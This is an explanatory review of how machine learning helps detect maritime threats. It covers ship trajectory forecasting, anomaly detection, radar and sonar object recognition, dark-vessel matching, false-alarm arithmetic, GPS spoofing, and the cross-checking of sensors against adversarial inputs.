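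They rebuilt several models and tested them on a month of Danish data and a month of US Gulf Coast data, using ships that were not in the training data. One was TrAISformer, a widely used transformer whose developers had reported an average error of 0.89 kilometres when predicting positions one hour ahead. That figure counts only the best of 16 guesses, which can't be identified on a real watch because the ship's future position isn't yet known. The table gives the errors on the Danish data.

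| Method | Error after 1 hour | Error after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| TrAISformer, best of 16 guesses | 1.05 km | 3.36 km |
| TrAISformer, one guess | 2.23 km | 8.46 km |
| Small recurrent network, one guess | 2.43 km | 8.51 km |
| Constant speed and course | 3.56 km | 16.53 km |

The learned models clearly predicted ships' positions better than the assumption that a ship will carry on as before. But an average error of more than two kilometres after an hour is large when monitoring ships near a cable. The much smaller recurrent network was nearly as accurate as the transformer, and slightly more accurate on the US data. Testing on ships that were also in the training data would have lowered TrAISformer's measured one-hour error by 23 to 27 per cent.

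Models that use absolute positions did worse in parts of the same regions that they had not trained on, where their errors were five to eight times as large as those of the constant-speed forecast. A detector built on such a model would probably flag ordinary ships throughout any new waters. A version of TrAISformer that uses positions relative to the ship had errors at most 1.2 times as large as those of the constant-speed forecast.

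Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AIS-LLM*, combined ship tracks with a small language model that also explains its forecast in writing. Near the Greek port of Piraeus, its average error over the next 24 minutes was 0.43 nautical miles, compared with 0.48 for the next best model. The gain is modest, and a better average forecast does not guarantee better detection. Most ships travel in straight lines most of the time, and *CRHT* (2026) notes that models tend to overfit to these paths and fail in complex manoeuvres, which are often what an operator cares about.

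A forecast also needs a measure of uncertainty. A ship three kilometres from its predicted position may be within the normal range near a junction but far outside it in a narrow channel. *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data* (2026) therefore argues for predicting a range of positions instead of a single point when the forecast is used to assess risk.

### Testing detectors without real threats

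No public dataset seems to contain the thousands of tracks from known smugglers and saboteurs that researchers would ideally use to test detectors. Real threats are rare, experts to label tracks are expensive and disagree about what is abnormal, and AIS messages contain nothing about intent. For example, nobody could have reliably labelled the Fitburg's track on the day.

Researchers therefore often alter normal tracks and test whether methods detect the changes. Because they know what they changed, they can calculate hit rates and compare methods fairly. In the broadest recent comparison, *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) inserted three types of anomaly into tracks of cargo ships and tankers off Western Australia and tested 16 methods. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen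 anomalous position higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

The last column below comes from a separate test of how many inserted anomalies were among the statistically rarest 10 per cent of positions. Choosing positions at random would find about 10 per cent of the anomalies.

| Inserted anomaly | Best AUROC of 16 methods | Found among the rarest 10% of positions |
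|---|---|---|
| Route deviation: speed and course change abruptly | 94% | 48% |
| Close approach: an invented ship passes within about 200 to 550 metres | 75% | 10% |
| Position jump: the ship appears to shift sideways at unchanged speed and course | 55% | 6% |

Methods that look for rare movements detected route deviations well but other anomalies poorly. A ship that comes dangerously close to another may be moving normally, and the danger is visible only when both tracks are considered together. In a further experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained detectors on labelled anomalies and gave them the relative motion of both ships. The best F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, rose from 16 to 42 per cent. The poor result for position jumps is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers scaled each jump to the track's normal variation, which may be tiny on a straight course.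 Detectors might still notice a ship that suddenly appears 50 kilometres away.

Artificial anomalies can also fail to resemble the threat that matters. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) describes a detector designed to help protect cables in the Baltic. It compares each voyage with the shortest navigable path and measures, among other things, the ship's speed and time near cables. The researchers trained a classifier on 858 real cargo voyages, treated as normal, and 858 artificial anomalies. On test voyages, it detected 122 of 171 anomalies (71 per cent) and wrongly flagged 38 of 172 normal voyages (22 per cent), giving a d′ of about 1.3.

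To imitate suspicious behaviour near a cable, Oliva and colleagues roughly doubled the ship's speed, but a dragging anchor should slow a ship down. The classifier may therefore have learned to flag fast ships near cables and ignore slow ones, the opposite of what a coastguard needs. Oliva and colleagues describe their results as a controlled stress test and acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real anomalies.

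The alternative is to use only real tracks, without labels showing which are suspicious. Hage and colleagues used a transformer to convert each of their 453,712 Danish voyages into a list of numbers, grouped similar voyages, and treated those far from every group as anomalies. At the setting they chose, 1.4 per cent of voyages were anomalous, which would be about 17 a day if that share held all year. The anomalous voyages tended to be fast, and were twice as likely as the others to be by vessels outside the main categories of cargo, tanker, fishing and pleasure craft. The researchers did not compare them with real incidents, so the method may be finding threats or just unusual kinds of ship.

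### Unusual but harmless

The best public evidence on what causes such alerts is limited and old. In *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet*, Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues (2020) asked experts at CLS, a satellite monitoring company that also employed two of the researchers, to explain some of GeoTrackNet's alerts. The experts could consult weather records, ships' logs and other sources that the model did not have.

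The cargo ship that left Brest and came back had just been in a shipyard, so it was most probably on a test trip after repairs rather than transferring goods at sea. Several ships slowed down on the same night in March 2017 because they had turned into a wind of about 30 knots. Others stopped briefly near the entrance to the English Channel, probably to switch to the cleaner fuel required there. The experts considered that last alert useful even if nobody meant any harm, because an engine that fails to restart can leave a ship drifting in a traffic lane.

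In each case, the explanation came from information outside the track. Some of this information could be added to the software, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking alerts against wind and current data. Comparing neighbouring ships would also help, since a headwind slows many ships whereas a dragging anchor slows only one. But most learned detectors examine one ship at a time, according to *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (2026). They also give little indication of whether an odd track comes from interference with satellite navigation, a faulty sensor on the ship or a radio fault.

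The opposite mistake, missing a hostile ship, is harder to study because a ship with an ordinary track raises no alert for an expert to review. A crew can carry contraband along a normal route at a normal speed. Illegal fishing can also look ordinary. Two longliners may follow almost the same track while one reports that it is fishing and the other reports that it is under way. Only the mismatch between the second boat's movements and its reported status suggests that something is wrong.

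## How does machine learning find ships and underwater objects that do not report themselves?

Ships that send no AIS messages still reflect radar pulses, appear in photographs and make noise, and mines on the seabed reflect sound. Software that searches images and recordings for them must first detect an object and then identify it.

### Why ships look bright to a satellite

Most public research on dark vessels uses *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR). A satellite sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path into one image, as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud. Researchers often use the Sentinel-1 satellites of the European Space Agency (ESA) because the images are free.

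Calm water looks dark to the satellite because it reflects slanting radar pulses away. A steel ship has many surfaces that meet at right angles and send pulses back the way they came. Sentinel-1 also records how much of the echo has changed its polarisation, the direction in which the wave vibrates. Flat water produces very little of this changed echo and a ship's structure produces more, so ships stand out best in this part of the signal.

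A boat's contrast with the water in a radar image depends on the boat and the weather. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* that metal hulls reflect radar better than wood or fibreglass, and that a ship gives a stronger echo when it is side-on to the radar. Rough water can appear bright enough in the image to hide a small boat.

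### How a classical detector sets its threshold

Engineers have long used *constant false alarm rate* (CFAR) detectors, first proposed in 1968, which set a new brightness threshold for every point in the image. A single threshold for the whole sea would either raise many false alarms in rough water or miss small boats in calm water.

A CFAR detector compares the brightness of one cell, often a single pixel, with the average of a ring of reference cells around it. It skips the cells in between so that a large ship does not count as part of its own background. Suppose the echoes from the sea follow an exponential distribution, in which weak echoes are common and strong ones increasingly rare. The threshold is then:

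threshold = N(P^(−1/N) − 1) × mean brightness of the reference cells

Here N is the number of reference cells and P is the chosen probability that a cell of empty sea will exceed the threshold. With N = 16 and P = 0.0001, the multiplier is 16 × (1.778 − 1), or about 12.45. If the surrounding sea has a mean brightness of 2, the threshold is about 24.9. If rougher water raises the mean to 5, the threshold rises to about 62. The detector therefore reports a boat with a brightness of 40 in the calmer sea but misses it in the rougher one, while the false alarm rate stays the same.

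If the detector used the sea's true mean brightness, a multiplier of 9.2 would be enough, because an echo whose brightness follows an exponential distribution exceeds 9.2 times its mean once in 10,000 cases. But an average of only 16 cells is sometimes too low by chance, so the multiplier has to be higher. With 56 cells, the multiplier falls to 10.0. A boat 11 times as bright as the average of its surroundings would be detected with 56 cells but missed with 16.

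A Sentinel-1 image has about 717 million pixels. With a false alarm probability of one in 10,000, about 72,000 of them would exceed the detection threshold even if the image showed nothing but open water. Detectors for whole satellite images therefore need far stricter settings, which make them miss more small boats.

The formula also assumes that the background is even and the ship is alone, as El-Darymli and colleagues (2018) note in *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*. A second ship in the ring raises the average and can hide the first. A detector handles this better if it ranks the reference cells and uses, for example, the value three-quarters of the way up. False alarms increase where calm water meets rough, because much of the ring around a rough-water cell may lie in calm water. In *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, Weinberg (2017) writes that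 the exponential distribution suited the low-resolution radars of the 1960s. Higher-resolution radars record more very bright echoes from the sea than it predicts.

### What a neural network adds

Rocks, ice, wind turbines and ships can all be bright enough to pass a CFAR test. A neural network trained on labelled examples can use shape, size and surroundings to tell them apart, and it can estimate a ship's length and type at the same time.

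Ships that were not broadcasting AIS are hard to label because there is no AIS record to match them to. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combined AIS matches and automatic detections with the judgement of trained analysts, who labelled 437 images by hand. The dataset has 991 images, mostly of European and West African waters, with 243,018 ships and fixed structures. The boxes around these objects cover only 0.005 per cent of the pixels.

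More than 2,000 competitors used the data in a contest in 2021. The winning model reached an F1 score of 0.77 for finding objects. If its precision and hit rate were equal, it missed 23 per cent of the objects, and 23 per cent of its detections were wrong. Within two kilometres of the shore, where there are many rocks and piers, the score was 0.53. The model was much better at telling ships from fixed structures such as oil platforms, with a score of 0.94.

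Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that helped run the contest, then led the 2024 mapping, which covered coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021. A CFAR detector picked out bright points, and a neural network analysed a small square of the image around each one. The network classified 97.5 per cent of its test squares correctly. This figure is not comparable with the contest score, because the network was tested only on points that the CFAR detector had already found and on labels that the experts were confident about. The mapping also left out the first kilometre from shore. In waters far from land where nearly all ships should have been broadcasting, the team estimated that at most about 2 per cent of detections were false.

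Scores depend on the test data. In *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) report an F1 score of 85.7 per cent on a public benchmark with sharp images, but 79.6 per cent on a small, separate set of coarser images that they had not used for training.

Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, tried to find ships in compressed summaries of radar images. The summaries take up a hundredth to a thousandth of the space of the originals, so they are quicker to send and process. The classifier had an AUROC of 95 per cent for telling image squares with a ship from squares without one. All the images came from around twelve busy US ports, so the classifier may do worse elsewhere.

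The labels also have a flaw that matters more for threat monitoring. Vinge and colleagues labelled a square "no vessel" if AIS showed no ship there, even if it contained a silent ship, a limitation they acknowledge. A classifier trained on these labels learns from some examples to treat silent ships as empty sea, and detecting one counts as an error in the test.

### Matching a detection to AIS

To pick out dark vessels, software has to match radar detections to AIS broadcasts. This is difficult because the image and the AIS messages rarely come from the same moment. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute, so it may be almost two kilometres from the position it reported five minutes earlier. Radar images also misplace moving objects. A car travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour on a coastal road can appear in the sea, over a kilometre from its true position. The 2024 mapping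 removed about 1 per cent of its detections because they might have been cars.

The simplest method assumes that each ship kept its last speed and course, and pairs it with the nearest detection. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, developed a method that uses probabilities instead, which the 2024 mapping adapted. Software uses a year of past traffic to map where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a reported position. It then scores each possible pair of ship and detection:

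score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the probability of finding the ship at that position. L_detect is the chance that the radar would detect a ship of its size there, and L_match reflects how well its registered length fits the length in the image. The software accepts the best pair, removes both from the list and repeats.

Software that matches detected ships to broadcasts needs a minimum score for a match. If the minimum is too low, a dark vessel (one that is not broadcasting) can receive another ship's name, and if it is too high, broadcasting ships are counted as dark. Paolo and colleagues (2024) calculated that about 17 million detections should have been of broadcasting ships, and chose the minimum that produced 17 million matches. This helps to get the total right, but individual matches can still be wrong because wrong matches and missed matches can cancel out. Such errors are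 acceptable on a world map, but they matter to a coastguard deciding which ship to inspect.

In the mapping, 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public AIS data, nor did 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers. Using the earlier version of the method, Kroodsma and colleagues estimated that vessels that were not broadcasting did about 35 per cent of the longline fishing north of Madagascar. Many of these vessels may have done nothing wrong, since some were too small to need AIS and others were probably broadcasting where satellites receive it poorly.

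An operator therefore needs to know whether a dark vessel ought to be broadcasting. This depends largely on gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Paltrinieri and colleagues estimated it from a ship's type, length and width. The average error was 14 per cent with the true length and width, but 58 per cent with measurements from the radar image. Those measurements were each off by about 18 per cent on average, and the errors multiply when used to estimate volume. If a ship's length, width and height are all overestimated by 18 per cent, its volume is overestimated by 64 per cent. A boat with a true tonnage of 200 could then appear to exceed the threshold of 300 for broadcasting on international voyages.

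Estimates of a ship's type can mislead too. The classifier in the 2024 mapping correctly labelled 90.5 per cent of ships as fishing or non-fishing in areas at least half a degree from its training areas, a stricter test than most. But it used only the ship's length and surroundings, such as water depth, temperature and the usual traffic. It would probably label a smuggler's boat on a fishing ground as a fishing boat if it were the right size.

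### What radar satellites miss

The share of ships that the 2024 mapping detected fell steeply with length, because the radar cannot resolve details smaller than about 20 metres.

| Length of ship | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Over 50 m | Over 95% |
| 25–50 m | About 80% |
| 15–20 m | About 60% |
| Under 15 m | Less than half |

These figures come from ships with AIS, whose positions were known when the image was taken. Dark vessels of the same length could be harder to detect if more of them are made of wood. Detection was also worse for ships less than a kilometre apart, which is a problem when looking for cargo transfers between ships at sea.

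The time between passes is an even greater limitation. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so a pair covers most coastal waters about every six days, and more often where neighbouring paths overlap. Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D took over as the pair in late June 2026, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*. A satellite on this schedule would very likely not have passed over the Fitburg during the seven hours or so that it dragged its anchor. Radar satellites of this kind are therefore better at showing where dark vessels gather than at raising an alarm.

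Matching should become easier, though. According to ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026), both satellites carry an AIS receiver as well as the radar, so they can collect broadcasts while taking the image.

### Cameras

Optical images show colour, shape and deck layout, which help identify the type of ship, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they also work in the dark. Cloud and fog still obscure their view, and a boat at nearly the same temperature as the water is hard to see. In both kinds of image, a neural network typically draws a box around each ship and assigns it a class and a confidence score.

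Small boats remain hard to detect even in sharper images. Global Fishing Watch is developing a detector for optical satellite images in which each pixel covers three metres. Vargas Poulsen (2026) writes in *Ask Global Fishing Watch* that a boat of five to ten metres fills only a few pixels, and that the detector easily confuses it with sun glint, a whitecap or another boat's wake.

In satellite images with pixels of 30 to 70 centimetres, a detector can try to distinguish many types of ship. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a detector that is meant to run on the satellite, to reduce the data it sends down. Its training images came from 68 scenes with 43 classes of vessel. Some ships appear in both the training and the test data, so the test results may overstate its accuracy.

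Background clutter hinders ship detection from shore cameras more than ship size does. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) tested several detectors on 1,000 images and found that moored and partly visible ships were harder to detect than moving ones because they often lay against cluttered quays. This matters for harbour protection, where a threat may be among moored ships.

### Mines and other objects on the seabed

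Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so underwater searches rely on sound. An underwater vehicle with *side-scan sonar* sends pulses to both sides and builds an image of the seabed line by line from the echoes. An object standing above the bottom produces a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where no sound reaches. The shadow often reveals more about the object than the echo does. If the sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed, an object half a metre high and 50 metres away casts a shadow 0.5 × 50 ÷ (10 − 0.5) = 2.6 metres long. *Synthetic aperture sonar* combines echoes from successive pulses, as SAR does, and can show details of a few centimetres at long range.

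Automatic target recognition software cuts out small squares around possible objects in sonar images, and a neural network classifies each as mine-like or not. A boulder or an old oil drum can have much the same echo and shadow as a mine. The seabed also causes errors. Sand ripples produce bright and dark bands that break up a mine's shadow, rocky ground is full of natural shadows, and soft mud can bury a mine so that it casts no shadow.

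Training data is scarce because mines are rare and navies seldom publish images of them. Navies can lay dummy mines and survey them, but this is expensive and covers only a few kinds of seabed. In *Underwater threat recognition*, Lopera Tellez (2019) sorted images from real exercises off Belgium by seabed complexity and by pixel size, which ranged from under 5 centimetres to over 10. An object half a metre across spans at least ten pixels in the finest images and fewer than five in the coarsest. Tests on these images supported dividing the work between software and operator.

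It is unclear how well the software performs on its own. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes its performance as close to human experts'. *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images* (Chacko and Grabert, 2024) compared a neural network with an experienced operator. The network classified each image in a fraction of a second but had a higher false alarm rate, possibly just because it had a lower threshold for calling an object mine-like.

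For a navy, the most useful test would use sonar images of a seabed that was absent from the training data, but public results of this kind seem to be scarce. If researchers instead split the images from one survey at random, neighbouring patches of the same seabed end up in both the training and the test data. A high score is then weak evidence that the model will work in another harbour.

### Recognising a ship by its noise

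Passive sonar sends out no sound, so a submarine or seabed sensor can listen without revealing its position. Underwater microphones record the noise of engines and propellers, and software turns it into a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each frequency is over time. Machinery appears as steady lines. A propeller adds a rhythm that depends on its speed and number of blades, so one with four blades turning twice a second produces eight beats a second. A neural network can classify the spectrogram much as it would a photograph.

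Researchers can collect training data by recording the sound of passing ships and labelling the recordings from AIS. This gives them plenty of recordings of merchant ships but none of submarines, and navies keep their own submarine recordings secret. Cargo ships and tankers are easy to confuse because they may have similar engines and propellers. A ship can also sound like a different one when its speed or load changes.

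The seabed also affects what an underwater microphone records. In shallow water, a ship's sound reaches the microphone both directly and by bouncing off the surface and the bottom, and the overlapping sounds strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. Rock reflects more sound than mud. The same ship can therefore produce different spectrograms in two places, and a network trained at one site may partly learn the acoustics of that site. Testing it on new recordings from the same microphone would not reveal the problem.

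### Combining sensors

To combine data from different sensors, software first converts their reports to the same time and map coordinates. It then decides which reports belong to the same object, for example by matching radar reports to AIS reports, and finally combines the evidence about what the object is.

The last step can use the odds form of Bayes' rule. In an invented case, 1 in 100 bright points in an area is a ship and the rest are rocks. A radar classifier outputs "ship" 20 times as often for ships as for rocks, and a camera classifier 10 times as often. If both output "ship" and their errors are independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of 67 per cent. But if the camera classifier was trained on labels from the radar and repeats all its mistakes, the second output adds no information, and the true probability is only 17 per cent (odds of 20:99).

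Combining sensors therefore helps most when they fail for different reasons. Bright objects in Sentinel-1 images sometimes produce faint copies a few kilometres away. Optical images have no such copies, so the 2024 mapping used both kinds of image to identify oil platforms and wind turbines, and classified 98.9 per cent of its test objects correctly. Platforms stay in place for months, but a ship will probably have moved before the second satellite arrives.

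Systems that combine several types of data to find dark vessels are at an earlier stage. *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design that uses radar, optical images and gaps in AIS tracks to calculate the probability that a contact is a dark vessel. The tests so far show that parts of the software work as intended, but they do not show how often it finds real dark vessels.

Combining sensors can also spread a mistake, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Suppose a fishing boat is broadcasting and a smuggler's boat 600 metres away is silent. The fishing boat's last AIS position is three minutes old and lies closer to the smuggler's radar echo than to its own. The software gives the smuggler's boat the fishing boat's name and marks the fishing boat as a dark vessel. A patrol goes to the wrong boat, and every centre that shares the picture receives the smuggler's track under the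 fishing boat's name.

Later reports may then seem to confirm the mistake. A second radar detects the smuggler where the track predicts, and the software adds the detection to the track under the same name. The operator now sees a named contact detected by two radars, but the radars confirm only that a boat is there. The name still comes from a single bad match. Much the same happened on Vincennes, where one misleading IFF reading led to an "F-14" label on a screen the whole team could see. If the display showed which sensor supplied the name and when, the operator would at least have a reason to check it.

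## Why can an accurate detector still produce mostly false alarms?

When threats are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are threats. Suppose a surveillance centre follows 10,000 tracks a day, of which 5 are threats, and its detector has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. This hypothetical detector is very good. Its d′ is 3.7, compared with about 1.3 for the Baltic cable detector that Oliva and colleagues tested on artificial anomalies.

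### The arithmetic of rare threats

On an average day, the detector produces these results:

| | Threats | Harmless tracks | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4.75 | 199.9 | 204.65 |
| No alert | 0.25 | 9,795.1 | 9,795.35 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Of the 204.65 alerts, 4.75 are correct, so precision is about 2.3 per cent. Although the detector classifies about 98 per cent of all tracks correctly, about 98 per cent of its alerts are false. If an operator needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 17 hours.

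With base rate b, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the general formula is:

precision = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, F. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent. For precision to reach 50 per cent, false alarms would have to fall to 4.75 a day, equal to the number of hits. That is a false alarm rate of 4.75 ÷ 9,995, or about 0.05 per cent, roughly one-fortieth of the present rate.

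The centre could also reach 50 per cent with the same detector by raising the alert threshold, but it would miss more threats. If the scores of threats and harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal width, the hit rate falls to about 61 per cent, so the detector finds about three of the five threats.

The original alerts are still useful because an alert raises the probability that a track is a threat from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 43. An operator who checked 205 tracks at random each day would find a threat about once every ten days.

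A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is calculated per position or per vessel. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, compared AIS positions from around the world with those predicted by a simple motion model. Over about ten weeks, only 1.5 per cent of the differences exceeded 5 kilometres, but a system that flagged every vessel with at least one difference that large would have flagged 36.1 per cent of vessels.

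Data from Korean coastal waters show a similar imbalance. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* describes a search of two months of AIS messages for interference with satellite navigation. After the researchers removed transmission errors, 5,242 of 37,460 vessels still showed physically implausible movements. Only 134 of these, or 2.6 per cent, belonged to events that looked like interference affecting several ships. This percentage is not a true precision, because nobody confirmed the cause of each event.

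### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed threat, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when:

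p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for raising an alert is a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so it is rational to raise an alert that has a 99.8 per cent chance of being false.

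If scores follow bell curves, the example detector's false alarm rate of 2 per cent is close to the best setting for that 1,000-to-1 cost ratio. The setting that gives 50 per cent precision would be best only if a miss cost about six times as much as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low for a severed cable, let alone a sunken ship.

The rule is harder to apply than to derive, because turning an anomaly score into a probability of threat requires examples of real threats, which are scarce.

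### When there are too many alerts to check

The rule also assumes that somebody checks every alert and that every false alarm does the same harm. One operator on an eight-hour watch can check only 96 of the day's 205 alerts. If threats are spread evenly among the alerts, the operator checks about 2.2 of the 4.75 threats that the detector flagged. The hit rate is therefore about 45 per cent for the detector and operator together, compared with 95 per cent for the detector alone. Once the operator has no time to spare, each further false alarm can keep them from checking a real threat.

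Ranking alerts by score and setting a daily limit can help a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, checking only the 50 highest-scoring tracks takes just over four hours and still finds about 86 per cent of threats. Misses rise from one every four days to about two every three days. These misses are systematic, because a smuggler who follows an ordinary route at an ordinary speed will rank low every time. A fixed limit also works badly on unusual days, when a storm may push hundreds of harmless ships to the top of the list.

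Grouping saves time by combining alerts that seem to have the same cause. If twenty ships slow down in the same headwind, the operator can dismiss all twenty alerts with one check. But if one of those ships is dragging an anchor, the operator dismisses its alert too.

Some interference detectors report an event only when several ships behave alike. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) required the reported positions of at least two ships to jump from the same area to almost the same point. This reduces false alarms but excludes every event that affects only one ship. Around Amsterdam, many apparent events still passed the test in a pattern that seemed to recur daily, and the paper presents them as an example of false positives.

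### The "cry wolf" effect

Operators who experience many false alarms may start to answer alerts slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied it in four experiments with 256 students, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system judged whether containers of the product were faulty. They decided what to do with each container while also doing arithmetic.

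The system always had a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. Only the base rate of faulty containers varied, so precision ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Participants practised with the system and then learned its actual error rates.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Those whose alarms were correct 70 or 90 per cent of the time answered nearly all of them, while those whose alarms were correct 10 per cent of the time answered only about 16 per cent by the second half. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored more than nine in ten.

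Ignoring alarms was often reasonable in this experiment. Both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 50 per cent for responding. When most alarms are false, people who cannot tell the true ones from the false ones therefore do best to ignore them all. The same behaviour would be a serious mistake on a watch where a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

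The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, when participants could spend about eight seconds checking an alarm. At 10 per cent precision they checked most alarms and made the right decision on 98 per cent of them. But the checks took time from other work. When precision was 50 per cent or less, participants completed about 61 arithmetic tasks on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

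Making the check take about 14 seconds changed little. Adding a third task in the last experiment had a much larger effect. When precision was 10 per cent, participants again ignored most alarms. When it was 30 per cent, they still checked more alarms than they ignored or accepted unchecked.

False alarms therefore do not always make people ignore a system. Their response depends partly on whether they have the means and time to check an alarm. False alarms also did not seem to make participants doubt the system when it was silent, although Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments that found this effect.

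It is uncertain how far these results apply to a naval watch. None of the participants was a trained operator, and each check gave them a definite answer within seconds, whereas a check at sea can take minutes without giving a clear answer. The example detector's precision of 2.3 per cent is also well below the lowest level that Manzey and colleagues tested, so the effect could be stronger at sea.

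### Why test results may not hold at sea

A detector's error rates can change after testing, and a small change can create a lot of work. If the false alarm rate in the example rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the centre gets about 405 alerts a day, which take 34 hours to check.

Bad weather and new waters can both cause false alarms. In new waters, a model may flag routes as abnormal because they are unfamiliar. AIS reception from shore also varies with conditions, so a ship may seem to have switched off its transmitter when the shore station has lost its signal.

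Traffic can also change abruptly in waters that a model's training data covers well. In the Strait of Hormuz, ships visible on AIS were making about 90 per cent fewer transits than before the war that began in February 2026, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British office that collects security reports from merchant ships. In the last full week of August, none of the ships with a known route used the official traffic lanes, where ships normally pass. A detector trained on the previous year's traffic would probably flag most of them.

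It had also become normal for ships there to sail without broadcasting on AIS. UKMTO counted 204 transits that week by combining AIS with other information, but only 59 in the AIS data alone. Many ships presumably had good reason to hide their position from attackers. Operators would have learned very little about which ships were hostile from an alert for every ship that wasn't broadcasting.

### Interference and false positions

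AIS normally broadcasts the position that a ship's satellite navigation receiver calculates, usually from GPS. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. *Spoofing* imitates them, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, which AIS then broadcasts. A harmless ship may seem to cross land or travel at an impossible speed through no fault of its crew.

Raymaker and colleagues searched for spoofing in data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 zones where several ships' positions went wrong together, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Outside reports supported 13 of these. In January 2025, they found false straight-line tracks in the Red Sea, the same pattern that appeared in the container ship MSC Antonia's track before it ran aground that May. A warning about the zone might have helped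 the ship's crew.

The number of affected ships depended on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 vessels met the strict test, which required 70 per cent of a ship's positions over half an hour to be implausible. When a single implausible position was enough, the count was 1,196. Stricter settings missed some of the smallest zones entirely.

More recent counts suggest that interference is common, although their definitions differ too much for a direct comparison:

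- Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking analysis, counted over 12,000 spoofing incidents between 13 and 24 June 2025, affecting more than 3,000 vessels. The reported positions of 97 per cent of these vessels jumped onto land, which created false port calls in Iran and set off alerts in several screening systems.
- In the first quarter of 2026, Windward counted about 978,000 jamming events, 98 per cent of them in the Middle East Gulf.
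- UKMTO received 618 reports of interference from ships in its area between January and late August 2026. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. It also recorded 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in a single week.

GPS interference can set off several of the simple rules at once. *What is GPS jamming*, from the international ports association IAPH, explains that affected ships may seem to visit ports or transfer cargo to each other.

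Some crews also falsify their own positions. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that had probably done so, depending on the threshold. Insurers and ports treat a missing position as a warning sign, so a false one may attract less attention. Where interference is common, an operator might reasonably blame it for any strange position and overlook one that a crew has falsified.

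### Checking sensors against each other

An attacker may also try to deceive the detector with *adversarial inputs*, which are images or signals altered to make a neural network detect an object that isn't there or miss one that is. A detector that does very well on ordinary test data can still fail on these.

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested a defence that compares AIS, radar and camera data. Each source has its own neural network to find contacts. The system then checks whether the other sensors detect the same contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the ship's size in the AIS data fits the radar echo. It keeps the contact but raises or lowers its confidence score based on these checks, and shows the operator the new score.

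The data came from an uncrewed boat in a test area near Plymouth, England. The table gives the average squared error of the confidence scores, where zero is perfect.

| Test | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Altered AIS and radar images | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Altered camera images | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 |
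| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Cross-checking worked best when only one source was wrong. Walter and colleagues argue that more false signals give the system more information to work with, but the system's error was much higher with three or five false signals than with one. This may be because false signals in different sources sometimes seemed to confirm each other.

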